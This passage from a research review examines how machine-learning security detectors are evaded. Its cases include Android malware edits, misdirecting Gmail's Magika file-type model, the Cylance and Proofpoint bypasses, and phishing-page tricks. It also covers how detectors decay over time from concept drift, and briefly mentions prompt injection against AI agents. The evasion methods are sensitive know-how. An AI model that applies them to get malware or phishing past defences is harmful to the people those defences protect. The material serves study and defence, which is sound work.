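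Pierazzi and colleagues also proved when such a search can succeed. A real attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists among the feature changes that real alterations could cause. If the attacker can also produce every one of those changes exactly, a real attack is certain to exist. This holds for images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately, but rarely for programs. A defender who shows that no feature-space attack exists within a wide enough set of feature changes has therefore ruled out real attacks too. But finding a feature-space attack does not show that any working program can carry it out.

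This gap gave Android malware detectors little protection. Pierazzi and colleagues collected about 170,000 apps and attacked two detectors with full knowledge of both. DREBIN scores an app by a weighted sum of its components. Sec-SVM is a hardened version with more even weights, so an attacker has to change more features. The researchers copied pieces of code from benign apps into malicious ones, in places where the code would never run. Every modified app they managed to build evaded the detector, and most took less than 100 seconds to alter.

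The success rate excludes apps on which the editing software crashed. The researchers checked that the altered apps installed and started, but inferred from the attack's design that the malicious part still worked. Even so, the result counts heavily against Sec-SVM. It forced the attack to change more features than DREBIN did, but the finished apps differed little, by measures such as size, from those that evaded DREBIN, so counting changed features had exaggerated its robustness. Before any attack, Sec-SVM also caught only 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, compared with 5,330 for DREBIN.

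Behavioural detectors are harder to test, because a program may do different things each time it runs. *Tarallo* (2025) presents an attack on such detectors. It runs each altered program five times in a sandbox and measures the share of runs that evade detection. Attacks that change only a program's features also remain in use, partly because earlier defences assumed them. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tests Windows malware detectors both with PGD on the features and with an attack that edits executable files without breaking them.

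### Attacking a model from outside

An attacker who cannot inspect the model can still mount a query attack by submitting inputs, seeing which ones the detector flags, and adjusting the next input accordingly. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) describes the pattern that most such attacks on images follow. The attacker picks a direction in which to change the image and finds how far to go before the detector's answer flips. The attacker then tries slightly different directions, keeps those that shorten the distance, and repeats, using the answers in place of the gradient. The first attack of this kind needed more than 100,000 queries, and later ones cut this by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

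Researchers had usually measured the cost of an attack by its total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues objected that a flagged query costs the attacker far more than one that passes, because a website may respond by suspending the account. They proposed

cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × penalty)

Debenedetti and colleagues found that at least half of the queries in existing attacks would have been flagged. The most efficient attack in their comparison typically needed 328 queries for an image, 244 of them flagged. If a website closed an account after every flagged upload, the attacker would use up 244 accounts on a single image. They redesigned several attacks to reduce flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but the new versions make more unflagged queries. In the worst case, the redesign cut flagged queries by less than half and needed at least 350 times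 as many unflagged ones. That trade would be worthwhile only if being flagged hurt the attacker about a thousand times as much as making a query.

Those counts are for images, which an attacker can change by any small amount. Programs cannot be changed this way, so query attacks on malware detectors search among changes that keep the program working. Demetrio and colleagues describe an earlier attack that needed thousands of queries and sometimes broke the program.

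A transfer attack needs few or no queries to the real detector. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, runs a white-box attack on the substitute, and sends the resulting input to the real detector. This often works because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to have similar gradients. In the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on only 100 files, labelled by the detector under attack. Their attacks succeeded almost as often as those with full knowledge of the detector.

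The substitute has to approximate the target detector well, and attackers cannot always build one that does. This may be less of an obstacle when the target is a real product. Some of the malware that Demetrio and colleagues altered to evade research models also got past well-known commercial products. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used only queries to train substitutes whose verdicts matched those of 11 real antivirus products about 97% of the time.

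### How 13 bytes could misdirect Gmail's scanners

According to Nasr and colleagues, Gmail checks attachments in stages to save computation, starting with signatures of known malware. If nothing matches, it identifies the file's type and passes the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDF documents or Windows programs. One of the tools that identify the type is Magika, a neural network that Google developed. It reads 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end.

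Magika, a model that identifies file types, improved Gmail's handling of ordinary files. Google reported that it identified them 12% better than the earlier rule-based tools and sent 11% more files to specialised scanners. But its developers said they had not designed it to withstand attack. Google also published the model with the parameters Gmail was using, so anyone could mount a white-box attack on it.

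Nasr and colleagues tested Magika on 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types it recognised. At first they ignored whether an altered file would still open, and changing 5 bytes was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time. They then took seven common formats and changed only bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as comments. Reaching the same success rate took 13 bytes, and with more changes the attack succeeded on every file. So few changes are enough partly because Magika reads only a small part of a large file, and 13 bytes are almost 1% of that input.

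The 90% is the rate at which Magika misidentified files, not the rate at which malware got through Gmail. Nasr and colleagues reported a single demonstration against the whole system. With permission from the Gmail team, they sent a malicious PDF to another account of their own, and Gmail delivered it. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so that it would pass the signature check. They also altered it to deceive a traditional file-type tool and removed ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail appeared to send anything with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. The file opened normally on a Linux computer, but the missing extension might stop it from opening elsewhere or put the recipient off. The demonstration proves that the route existed, but it is little evidence of how useful the route would have been to criminals.

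Nobody had thought of Magika as a malware detector, but the security of the detectors behind it depended on its output, which determined where each file went. The researchers did not have to fool the PDF scanner because their file went to a different one, so a better PDF scanner would not have helped. Suppose that in a system like this the PDF scanner catches 99% of the malicious PDFs it receives, and the other scanners catch none. If an attacker can misdirect 90% of the malicious PDFs, the system catches 9.9% of them, and a perfect PDF scanner would raise this only to 10%.

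The researchers then looked for a defence that would leave Magika accurate on ordinary files. When they retrained the model and kept the new version private, an attack prepared on one substitute model succeeded about 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes. But an attacker who trained many substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once did nearly as well as one with the real model. Three other defences slowed such an attacker without stopping the attack: changing the network's architecture, reading bytes from secret positions in the file, and publishing a version of the model whose gradients deliberately differed from those of the private one. Adversarial training, at its strongest setting, cut accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to below 90%.

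The defence Google deployed scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one round of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a common cipher that substitutes and mixes bytes within blocks of 16 in each round. It applies only one round because full encryption would destroy the patterns the model needs to recognise. The private model is trained on the scrambled bytes and loses little accuracy. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

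Without the key, an attacker who changes a byte cannot compute what input the model will receive. Substitute models also help little, because each learns from bytes scrambled under a different key. Nasr and colleagues simulated a well-resourced attacker who knew the method and trained 512 substitutes with different keys. By changing 50 bytes, this attacker succeeded 20% of the time.

The scrambling should not be credited with the whole improvement from 90% to 20%, because the 13-byte attack used Gmail's exact model, while the 50-byte attack used only substitute models. Still, the failed defences suggest that keeping the model private would have achieved little by itself against an attacker with that many substitutes.

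The defence's dependence on secrecy is less worrying than usual because only a key and the model parameters are secret. The attacker can know everything else about the design, as in ordinary cryptography, and if the key leaks, Google can train a new model with another one. Keeping the reading positions secret gave Gmail less protection, because there were few plausible choices. An attacker could cover them with enough substitutes or narrow them down by sending test files.

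Anyone who obtains the key and the model can still carry out the white-box attack. The 20% figure covers only transfer attacks, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that enough queries could still defeat the defence. An attacker also has no reason to stop at 50 bytes, and changing enough bytes, even at random, can make the defended model misidentify a file.

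## Do real attackers bother to attack the model?

Everyone who attacked a detector in the previous section was a researcher, except the spammers who pad their messages with harmless words. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers defeat learned systems with simple tactics, and that companies have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. The idea came from the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar, where participants from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

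Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to examine web pages. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at 100 of the others.

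*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reused those 100 pages and listed the tricks on them. The criminals changed the styling of the company's name on 25 pages, used a blurry logo on 23, used cropping on 20 and omitted the logo on 13. None of these tricks requires knowledge of the model's internals.

The 100 pages are a selective sample because they came from those the detector was unsure about. If an attacker had altered a page until the detector confidently called it benign, no expert would have received it. The sample would therefore miss any gradient attack or crude trick that fully succeeded. The criminals' intentions are also hard to know, since a blurry logo may just be a bad copy.

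A better reason to expect crude attacks is that an attacker who can get through with little effort doesn't need anything more sophisticated. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. A criminal might well prefer the quicker attack, but research papers rarely measure how long an attack takes. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted people's time.

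Large systems also hide the model from the attacker. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, and the first ones block attacks that depend on volume, such as repeated queries. Its deep learning models work mainly at the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision combines results from several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer cannot easily tell what caused it.

When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the paper in 2023, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

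### What practitioners report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Twenty-four (17.3%) had seen someone circumvent one of their AI systems, but only five (3.6%) described an attack on the model itself. Three reported evasion. One described job seekers who spammed a system to find the best strategy, and the other two described recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that they doubted were deliberate. The remaining two respondents reported poisoning. In one case, a partner company's employees felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

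The 3.6% is a rough figure. Nine of the 24 gave no usable description, and if all nine had seen attacks on a model, the share would be 10%. Another respondent, answering a later question, described users who tested different comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse models, then shared their findings. That is a manual query attack, but Grosse and colleagues did not count it among the five. The survey also covered many fields where attackers have little motive. Only 15 respondents worked in IT security, and they considered evasion more relevant than the others did.

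A second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do to their systems. Grosse and colleagues found that the conditions for white-box evasion held in 4.1% of cases and those for black-box evasion in 34.6%. They also compared the number of queries open to outsiders with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed:

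| Number of queries | Systems that allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The remaining 19.1% of practitioners did not answer. Few systems set their query limit in the range where most of the attacks fall, which Grosse and colleagues took as a sign that researchers assume unrealistic conditions. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also fits within a higher limit, and about 24% of the systems allowed more than 1,000. An attack may still fail even if the limit allows enough queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested such attacks on commercial cloud services and found them less effective than earlier papers had reported.

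There are few public records of AI security incidents. For *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024), Grosse and colleagues combined earlier reports with new ones and had only 32 incidents. Many stemmed from a failure to follow ordinary good practice in security and privacy.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., September 2026) says that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers to attacks optimised against a model. This claim is based on earlier work by Apruzzese, Grosse and their colleagues, so it should not count as new evidence that attackers' preferences have not changed since.

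### Can an outsider reach an intrusion detector?

Network intrusion detectors look especially hard to attack because they sit inside the network they protect. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026, first released in 2023) make this case with an attack tree, a diagram of the steps an attacker must complete. Outsiders can see neither the model nor its outputs, which rules out white-box attacks and query attacks. They can still change traffic at random, with inconsistent results, or mount a transfer attack. elShehaby and Matrawy also found that regular retraining can weaken gradient attacks, even if the new training data contain no attacked examples.

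This argument holds only if the attacker is outside the network and gets no feedback. An intruder who already controls a computer in the network, or a dishonest employee, may be able to see the alerts. If many companies buy the same detector, a criminal can buy it too and test traffic against a private copy. An attacker also learns something each time a detector blocks a connection, though much less if the detector only alerts staff. Transfer attacks need no feedback, so the paper's case against them depends on how hard it is to get suitable data for training a substitute model.

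elShehaby and Matrawy built on this argument in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026). They tried about 2,200 neural network configurations against three gradient attacks and found that networks with few layers and a reduced set of features resisted best. The attacks had full access to the model and could change its features directly. The authors acknowledged that this was highly unrealistic, but reasoned that a network able to withstand such a generous attacker would be an even safer choice in practice.

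A network that resists a gradient attack may still be open to the blind changes that elShehaby and Matrawy consider most practical. The gradient attack may fail only because the gradient is uninformative, as in the PDF experiment.

### Commercial products that researchers evaded

In July 2019, two researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber published a way around Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network. According to SC Media, they noticed that the product was biased in favour of a popular video game, because Cylance had put some of the game's program files on a list of trusted software. They used the good-word trick from the toy example, adding strings from the game's main program to the end of malicious files.

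SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reported that the trick worked on all the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The researchers spent about a week on the analysis, the bypass and the blog post, and did not contact Cylance before publishing. Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July and fully fixed it with an automatic update, according to *Cylance Affected* (2019), its statement on the website of the CERT Coordination Center, which tracks software flaws. The center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) describes the flaw as affecting the product before 21 July, so the fix seems to have taken about three days.

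In the other well-known case from 2019, Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into message headers, the technical lines that most readers never see. According to *CVE-2019-20634*, MITRE's entry for the flaw in a public catalogue, anyone who collected these scores could train a copy of the model and use it to learn how to write emails that scored better. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that researchers did this and then got past the live system. Proofpoint's filter thus gave outsiders the kind of feedback that elShehaby and Matrawy assume they lack, and the designers of an intrusion detector could make a similar mistake.

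Like the Gmail demonstration, these cases show that a small team could defeat a commercial product, but they aren't evidence that criminals did. Nasr and colleagues used gradients in their Gmail attack, but accepted that a real attacker might use trial and error instead.

### Phishing pages that criminals altered

Criminals have adapted to detectors that compare a web page's appearance with that of the brand it imitates. Push Security's *Visual obfuscation* describes phishing kits (ready-made software for running fake login pages) that let users vary layouts, backgrounds, logos and colours almost without limit. One kit, NakedPages, gives the page a new random title each time it loads. Push Security is a vendor with an interest in making the threat look serious, but a random page title seems to have no purpose except to confuse automated checks.

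Such changes can be simple and still work. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness* (2024) tested image-based detectors on more than 450,000 real phishing sites and examined thousands of failures by hand. Some detectors recognise the brand by its logo and then check whether the web address belongs to that brand. If the page has no logo, these detectors cannot identify the brand, so they cannot check the address.

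So some criminals do attack the model, in the sense that they exploit its weaknesses on purpose. But there is no evidence that they calculate their changes from gradients or substitute models.

### Have AI agents made attacks cheap?

Skilled work was a large part of what the attacks required in the Cylance case and in the 2021 contest. An AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, could do much of that work. Other obstacles would remain, since a website can still limit queries and close an account after a flagged upload. Agents should therefore help attackers most when they can test a private copy of the detector as often as they need to, as with antivirus software.

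The 2026 evidence on agents mostly concerns crimes other than attacks on models. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in the Korean column *AI & Law*, describes a case that Google published in September. An attacker who had broken into a cloud system used AI to plan, build and carry out a large theft of login credentials in under six hours. Lee does not mention any attempt to deceive a detector.

AI tools have also become targets. Pustozerova and colleagues report a growing number of incidents involving AI agents. Some of these incidents used prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions hidden in the data it reads.

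In late October 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) called it the biggest hack in the history of cryptocurrency and attributed it to North Koreans. According to Binance's account, reported in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026), months of preparation included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

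The AI tool belonged to Binance itself. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the use of the victim's own AI was the only new part of the theft and that the other steps needed no AI.

Nobody had confirmed that the thieves also used AI hacking tools, but Lee thought it likely because they had got into one of the world's best-defended exchanges. This is weak evidence, since patient criminals broke into well-defended companies long before such tools existed. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, also stressed that AI helps attackers when he spoke to the Oxford Union a week after the theft (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*), but he had an obvious interest in presenting the attackers as formidable.

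Segal's interpretation fits the known facts better. But hijacking a company's AI tool is different from getting a malicious input past a detector, so the theft doesn't show whether criminals have become better at evasion.

### What missing evidence can show

A successful evasion leaves few traces. Before it can enter a public record, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to an input that a model misjudged, and publish the finding. Suppose that the chances of these steps are 20%, 10% and 5%. Each attack then has a chance q of 1 in 1,000 of being recorded. If there are n attacks and each is recorded or missed independently of the others, the chance that the record contains none of them is

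(1 − q)ⁿ

With 500 attacks this comes to 61%, so an empty database would be the most likely outcome even though attacks were fairly common. If q were 1%, the chance would be only 0.7%, and an empty database would be strong evidence that there had been far fewer than 500 attacks. The real value of q is unknown, but it is probably low for companies that do not want customers to know their detector failed.

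In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied phishing emails that were sent to five companies over ten months and passed every security layer. The researchers had these emails only because the recipients recognised and reported them, so the study is missing any message that fooled both the filters and the recipient.

Attackers' use of gradients is even harder to observe. An investigator who has a malicious file padded with harmless text may be unable to tell whether the attacker chose the text with a gradient, copied it from a video game or found it by luck, because the file looks much the same in each case.

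The absence of recorded gradient attacks is better evidence that attackers don't need them than that models would withstand them. If detectors regularly stopped criminals who had no easier option, more criminals would have a reason to learn advanced methods, and some cases would probably have come to light. Stolen passwords and missing logos apparently still work well enough. A defender can reasonably deal with those first, but success would give attackers more reason to attack the model, and past incidents are not evidence of how well it would hold up then.

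## Why do detectors lose accuracy over time, and what slows the loss?

A detector can lose accuracy even if no attacker has studied it. It learns from inputs that existed at training time, while developers and criminals keep writing new programs that differ more and more from the old ones. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, note that criminals change their malware to add functions as well as to evade detection.

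### What can change

The distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of features x and label y. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) describes how common each set of features is, and P(y | x) is the chance that an input with those features is malicious. P(y) is the overall share of malicious inputs, and P(x | y) describes how common each set of features is among malicious inputs and among benign ones.

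Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, when a new version of Android comes out, both benign and malicious apps start to call its new functions. Many of the detector's inputs then have combinations of features that were rare or absent in its training data, and its estimates of P(y | x) for these inputs are little better than guesses. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (2025) considers only shifts that leave P(y | x) fixed.

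Under label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. A wave of phishing does this to an email filter if the new messages look like the old ones. This is the easiest shift to correct, provided that someone can estimate the new share of malicious inputs. If the share was π in training and is π′ in use, then for any input

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of malicious and benign files gives a file a 50% probability of being malicious. If only 10% of files in deployment are malicious, the correct probability is 10%. The defender can correct for this by moving the threshold, without retraining.

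P(y | x) can also change in its own right, so that the same features come to mean something else. A remote-control program may nearly always be a legitimate support tool until criminals start installing it on their victims' machines. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022), in *Learn to Adapt*, call this real drift, and a change in P(x) alone virtual drift. Some writers reserve "concept drift" for real drift, but in malware research it usually covers any shift over time. To correct real drift, the defender needs new labels or a new feature that separates criminal from legitimate use of the tool.

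### Why laboratory scores hid the problem

Researchers commonly tested malware detectors by ten-fold cross-validation. They shuffled their files, split them into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, then repeated this until each part had served as the test set. Shuffling puts files from every month into both the training and test sets, so the detector trains on files newer than some of those it is tested on. This helps it a great deal because malware comes in families of closely related programs, and one member in the training set may be enough for the detector to recognise the others. In use, however, a detector meets new families before anyone has labelled any of their members.

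*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much cross-validation overstates the performance of Android detectors on later apps. DREBIN, a weighted-sum detector, had an F1 score of 0.91 out of 1 in cross-validation, but 0.58 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. The score of MaMaDroid, which models the calls between an app's functions, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

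Many tests also contained far too much malware, which raises precision and therefore F1. MaMaDroid's developers reported an F1 of up to 0.99 in a test where 86% of the apps were malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid on older apps, 90% of them malware, and tested it on newer ones. Its F1 was 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malware and 0.30 when 10% were, which is closer to the real share. Flagging every app would score 0.95 and 0.18 on those test sets, so the 0.96 is almost no evidence that MaMaDroid can distinguish malware from harmless apps.

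### TESSERACT's rules and its measure of decay

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a fair test:

1. Every training example is older than every test example.
2. The benign and malicious examples in each test period come from the same period. Otherwise the detector may tell them apart by age, for instance by whether they call a recently introduced function.
3. The share of malware in the test set is close to the share in actual use.

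The third rule doesn't apply to the training set, where the defender may choose any share that works well.

To apply the rules, they drew 129,728 apps dated January 2014 to December 2016 from AndroZoo, a public collection of apps from Google Play and other markets. Estimates of the share of malware among Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and they used 10%. They counted an app as benign if no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. They left out apps flagged by one to three products, about 13% of AndroZoo.

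They then summarised performance over time in one number, the area under time (AUT). If f₁, f₂, …, f_N are the scores in N successive months,

AUT = [ (f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_{N−1} + f_N)/2 ] / (N − 1)

For monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55. They add up to 2.10, and dividing by 3 gives an AUT of 0.70.

A detector that scored 0.7 every month would have the same AUT as the declining detector in the example, but most defenders would prefer the steady one in the fifth month. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) therefore also reports the Theil–Sen slope, the median of the slopes between all pairs of months. The declining detector's six slopes range from −0.20 to −0.10 a month, with a median of about −0.14, while the steady detector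 has a slope of zero.

Over the 24 test months, DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses DREBIN's features, had the highest AUT at 0.64, followed by DREBIN at 0.58 and MaMaDroid at 0.32. DREBIN did better than DeepDrebin in the first few months. MaMaDroid had the lowest AUT even though its F1 score was the highest of the three in the original papers.

Some of MaMaDroid's loss was avoidable. Raising the share of malware in its training set from 10% to 50% increased its AUT to 0.53 without requiring more labels. The change cut missed malicious apps from 5,689 to 2,689 but raised false alarms from 274 to 4,160. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many alarms analysts can handle.

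### Faults in the data that the rules don't catch

A dataset that follows all three rules can still give misleading results. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared five detectors on two respected Android datasets that follow the rules, APIGraph and Transcendent, over the same years, 2014 to 2018. Every detector scored consistently higher on APIGraph. One likely reason is that its creators labelled an app malicious only if at least 15 antivirus products flagged it, compared with four for Transcendent, so its malware may be easier to recognise.

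The dates can be wrong too. Researchers often used the date stored in an app's code. Pendlebury and colleagues, who used this date, checked it for 25,000 apps against the date of first submission to VirusTotal and found no mismatch. But attackers can easily change the stored date, and Android's development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. Chow and colleagues also found that the dates on which VirusTotal received malicious apps in 2023 matched their Google Play publication dates no better than random dates did. They recommend using publication dates to model what an app market contains.

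Old malware also makes the loss of accuracy harder to study, because it keeps circulating for years. Chow and colleagues recreated the Transcendent dataset twice, from AndroZoo as it stood in 2019 and in 2025, and got different mixtures of malware families for the same years. Of the other Android datasets they surveyed, 95% violated at least three of their recommendations.

Such faults are common in computer security research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 papers from leading conferences for ten pitfalls, such as unrepresentative samples and training on information that would not be available in practice, and found at least three in every paper.

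The most damaging pitfall may be relying on a clue that exists only in the dataset. Jacobs and colleagues (2022) approximated published network security models with small, readable decision trees and found that some models relied on artefacts of their data. An intrusion detector, for example, could rely on the counter in each internet packet, which drops by one at every router the packet passes. If all the attacks in a dataset came from one laboratory machine, that counter could be enough to separate them from normal traffic. The detector would score almost perfectly in the laboratory and fail as soon as someone attacked from elsewhere. Splitting the data by date would not reveal the fault, since the later attacks came from the same machine.

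### How fast detectors decay on current data

The longest record for Android is LAMDA, a dataset of just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, without 2015. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, keeping the last month of each year for testing. The best of them in those months was a series of decision trees like the EMBER2024 model:

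| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

As the detector aged, it lost the ability to detect new malware, while its false alarms fell slightly. An owner who watched only the number of false alarms would have thought it was doing well.

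The decay was uneven. F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, was higher from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018, and fell again from 2023 to 2024. For the last years, the share of malware the detector missed is a better guide than F1, which is hard to interpret because the share of apps that were malware varied so much. Haque and colleagues aimed for 50,000 benign and 50,000 malicious apps a year but found only 23 malicious ones for 2025. If they had 50,000 benign apps for that year and the detector wrongly flagged 1.3% of them, its F1 could not exceed 0.07 even if it caught all the malware.

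Label errors seem to be a minor cause of the decay. Haque and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with malware that exactly four antivirus products had flagged, then exactly five, and so on up to 13. With four products, F1 fell from 0.85 in the held-out months to 0.24 in 2016 and 2017. With 13, where the labels should be much more reliable, it fell by nearly the same amount, from 0.84 to 0.21.

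Newer detectors that learn from fresh labels every month still lose accuracy. Herzog and colleagues tested ten of them on an extended version of Hypercube, a dataset that Chow and colleagues built to follow their own recommendations. The detectors trained on 67,953 apps from 2021. Each month they classified the new apps and then received correct labels for 400 of them. Over the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024, the best average F1 was only 0.44, achieved by *DRMD* (2025), which learns by trial and error how to classify apps and when to decline to classify them. Every detector's F1 fell, by 0.008 to 0.016 a month.

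Detectors score much better in the same kind of test on older data. With 400 labels a month, the best F1 was 0.93 on APIGraph and 0.90 on Transcendent, and scores hardly fell over time. A claim that a method copes with drift therefore means little without the name of the dataset. Hypercube is probably closer to what defenders face today, but its scores may be too pessimistic because Herzog and colleagues counted an app as malicious if as few as two antivirus products flagged it.

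Evidence for Windows is less worrying, but it covers a shorter period. Joyce and colleagues concluded that their EMBER2024 model resisted drift over the twelve weeks after training. The model faced little new malware in that time, since families that were absent from the training data and had at least ten files in the test set supplied only 2,709 of the 303,000 malicious test files (less than 1%). Twelve weeks is also too short a period to show what would happen over several years. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) did find weaker drift in case studies of Windows programs and PDF files than in 259,230 Android apps.

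### What the remedies cost

A defender can pay for accuracy by buying labels or by setting inputs aside. Pendlebury and colleagues compared the two over their 24 test months:

| Remedy | Labels bought | Apps set aside (DREBIN / MaMaDroid) | AUT, DREBIN | AUT, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Abstention | 0 | 10,283 / 3,595 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Label the most uncertain 1% | 709 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
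| Label the most uncertain 5% | 3,589 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Label the most uncertain 25% | 17,989 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Label everything | 71,988 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The first labels help the most. Labelling 1% of the apps gave DREBIN more than half the improvement of labelling all of them, and labelling more than 25% brought no further improvement. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 1% of the apps takes nine working days over two years, and labelling all of them takes 900.

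Abstention requires no labels, but someone has to deal with the quarantined apps. DREBIN reached almost the same AUT by setting aside 10,283 apps as by learning from 709 labels. If analysts had to check every quarantined app, abstention would take over 14 times as much of their time as labeling. Abstention made MaMaDroid perform worse.

### Noticing drift without labels

A defender may want to know whether the data have changed before paying for a fix. Drift tests can check this without labels by comparing only the features of old and new inputs, whereas measuring a drop in accuracy requires labels.

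A widely used test is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a function k that gives the similarity of two inputs, near 1 if their features are almost the same and near 0 if they are very different. Then

MMD² = (average k within the old batch) + (average k within the new batch) − 2 × (average k between the batches)

If the average similarity is 0.8 within the old batch, 0.7 within the new one and 0.75 between the two batches, the result is 0 and there is no sign of drift. If the similarity between the batches is 0.5, the result is 0.5.

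To judge whether such a value could be due to chance, the tester pools the two batches, then repeatedly splits the pool at random into two batches and recomputes MMD². The p-value is the share of random splits that give a value at least as large as the original. If the p-value is below a chosen level, such as 0.05, the tester flags drift.

Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared MMD with two other tests. One groups the files of neighbouring periods into clusters and reports drift if the clusters become noticeably more or less distinct. The other uses a one-class support vector machine, a model that learns a boundary around most of the old data, and reports drift if the proportion of new files outside the boundary rises.

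All three tests measure only changes in P(x). They can raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as a new version of Android, and they cannot detect real drift that leaves the mix of features unchanged. If criminals replaced some of the legitimate users of the remote-control tool, it would appear just as often, and no test on its features could detect the change.

Some methods score individual inputs instead of whole batches. CADE, which Yang and colleagues published in 2021, learns to place similar programs close together and flags any input that lies unusually far from the centre of every known class. Haque and colleagues found that CADE had an F1 of 0.89 on APIGraph but only 0.44 on LAMDA, where it missed 47% of the malware and wrongly flagged 17% of the benign apps.

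Distance can be a poor guide because, as Herzog and colleagues found on Hypercube, CADE's errors were concentrated among apps close to the centre of a known class. Such malware resembles the known class, so a search for unfamiliar inputs misses it. Many drift studies use sparse data, which makes these failures easy to miss. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), for example, could use only five of the 240 available families because most of the others had too few samples.

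### Setting doubtful inputs aside

A detector that abstains needs a measure of doubt. The simplest is the model's own confidence, but a neural network can be very confident about an input unlike anything it has seen. Transcend, published by Jordaney and colleagues in 2017, and its 2022 successor Transcendent instead ask how unusual the input would be as a member of the class that the model has chosen. This is called conformal evaluation. It works as follows:

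1. Keep some labelled examples out of training. These are the calibration set.
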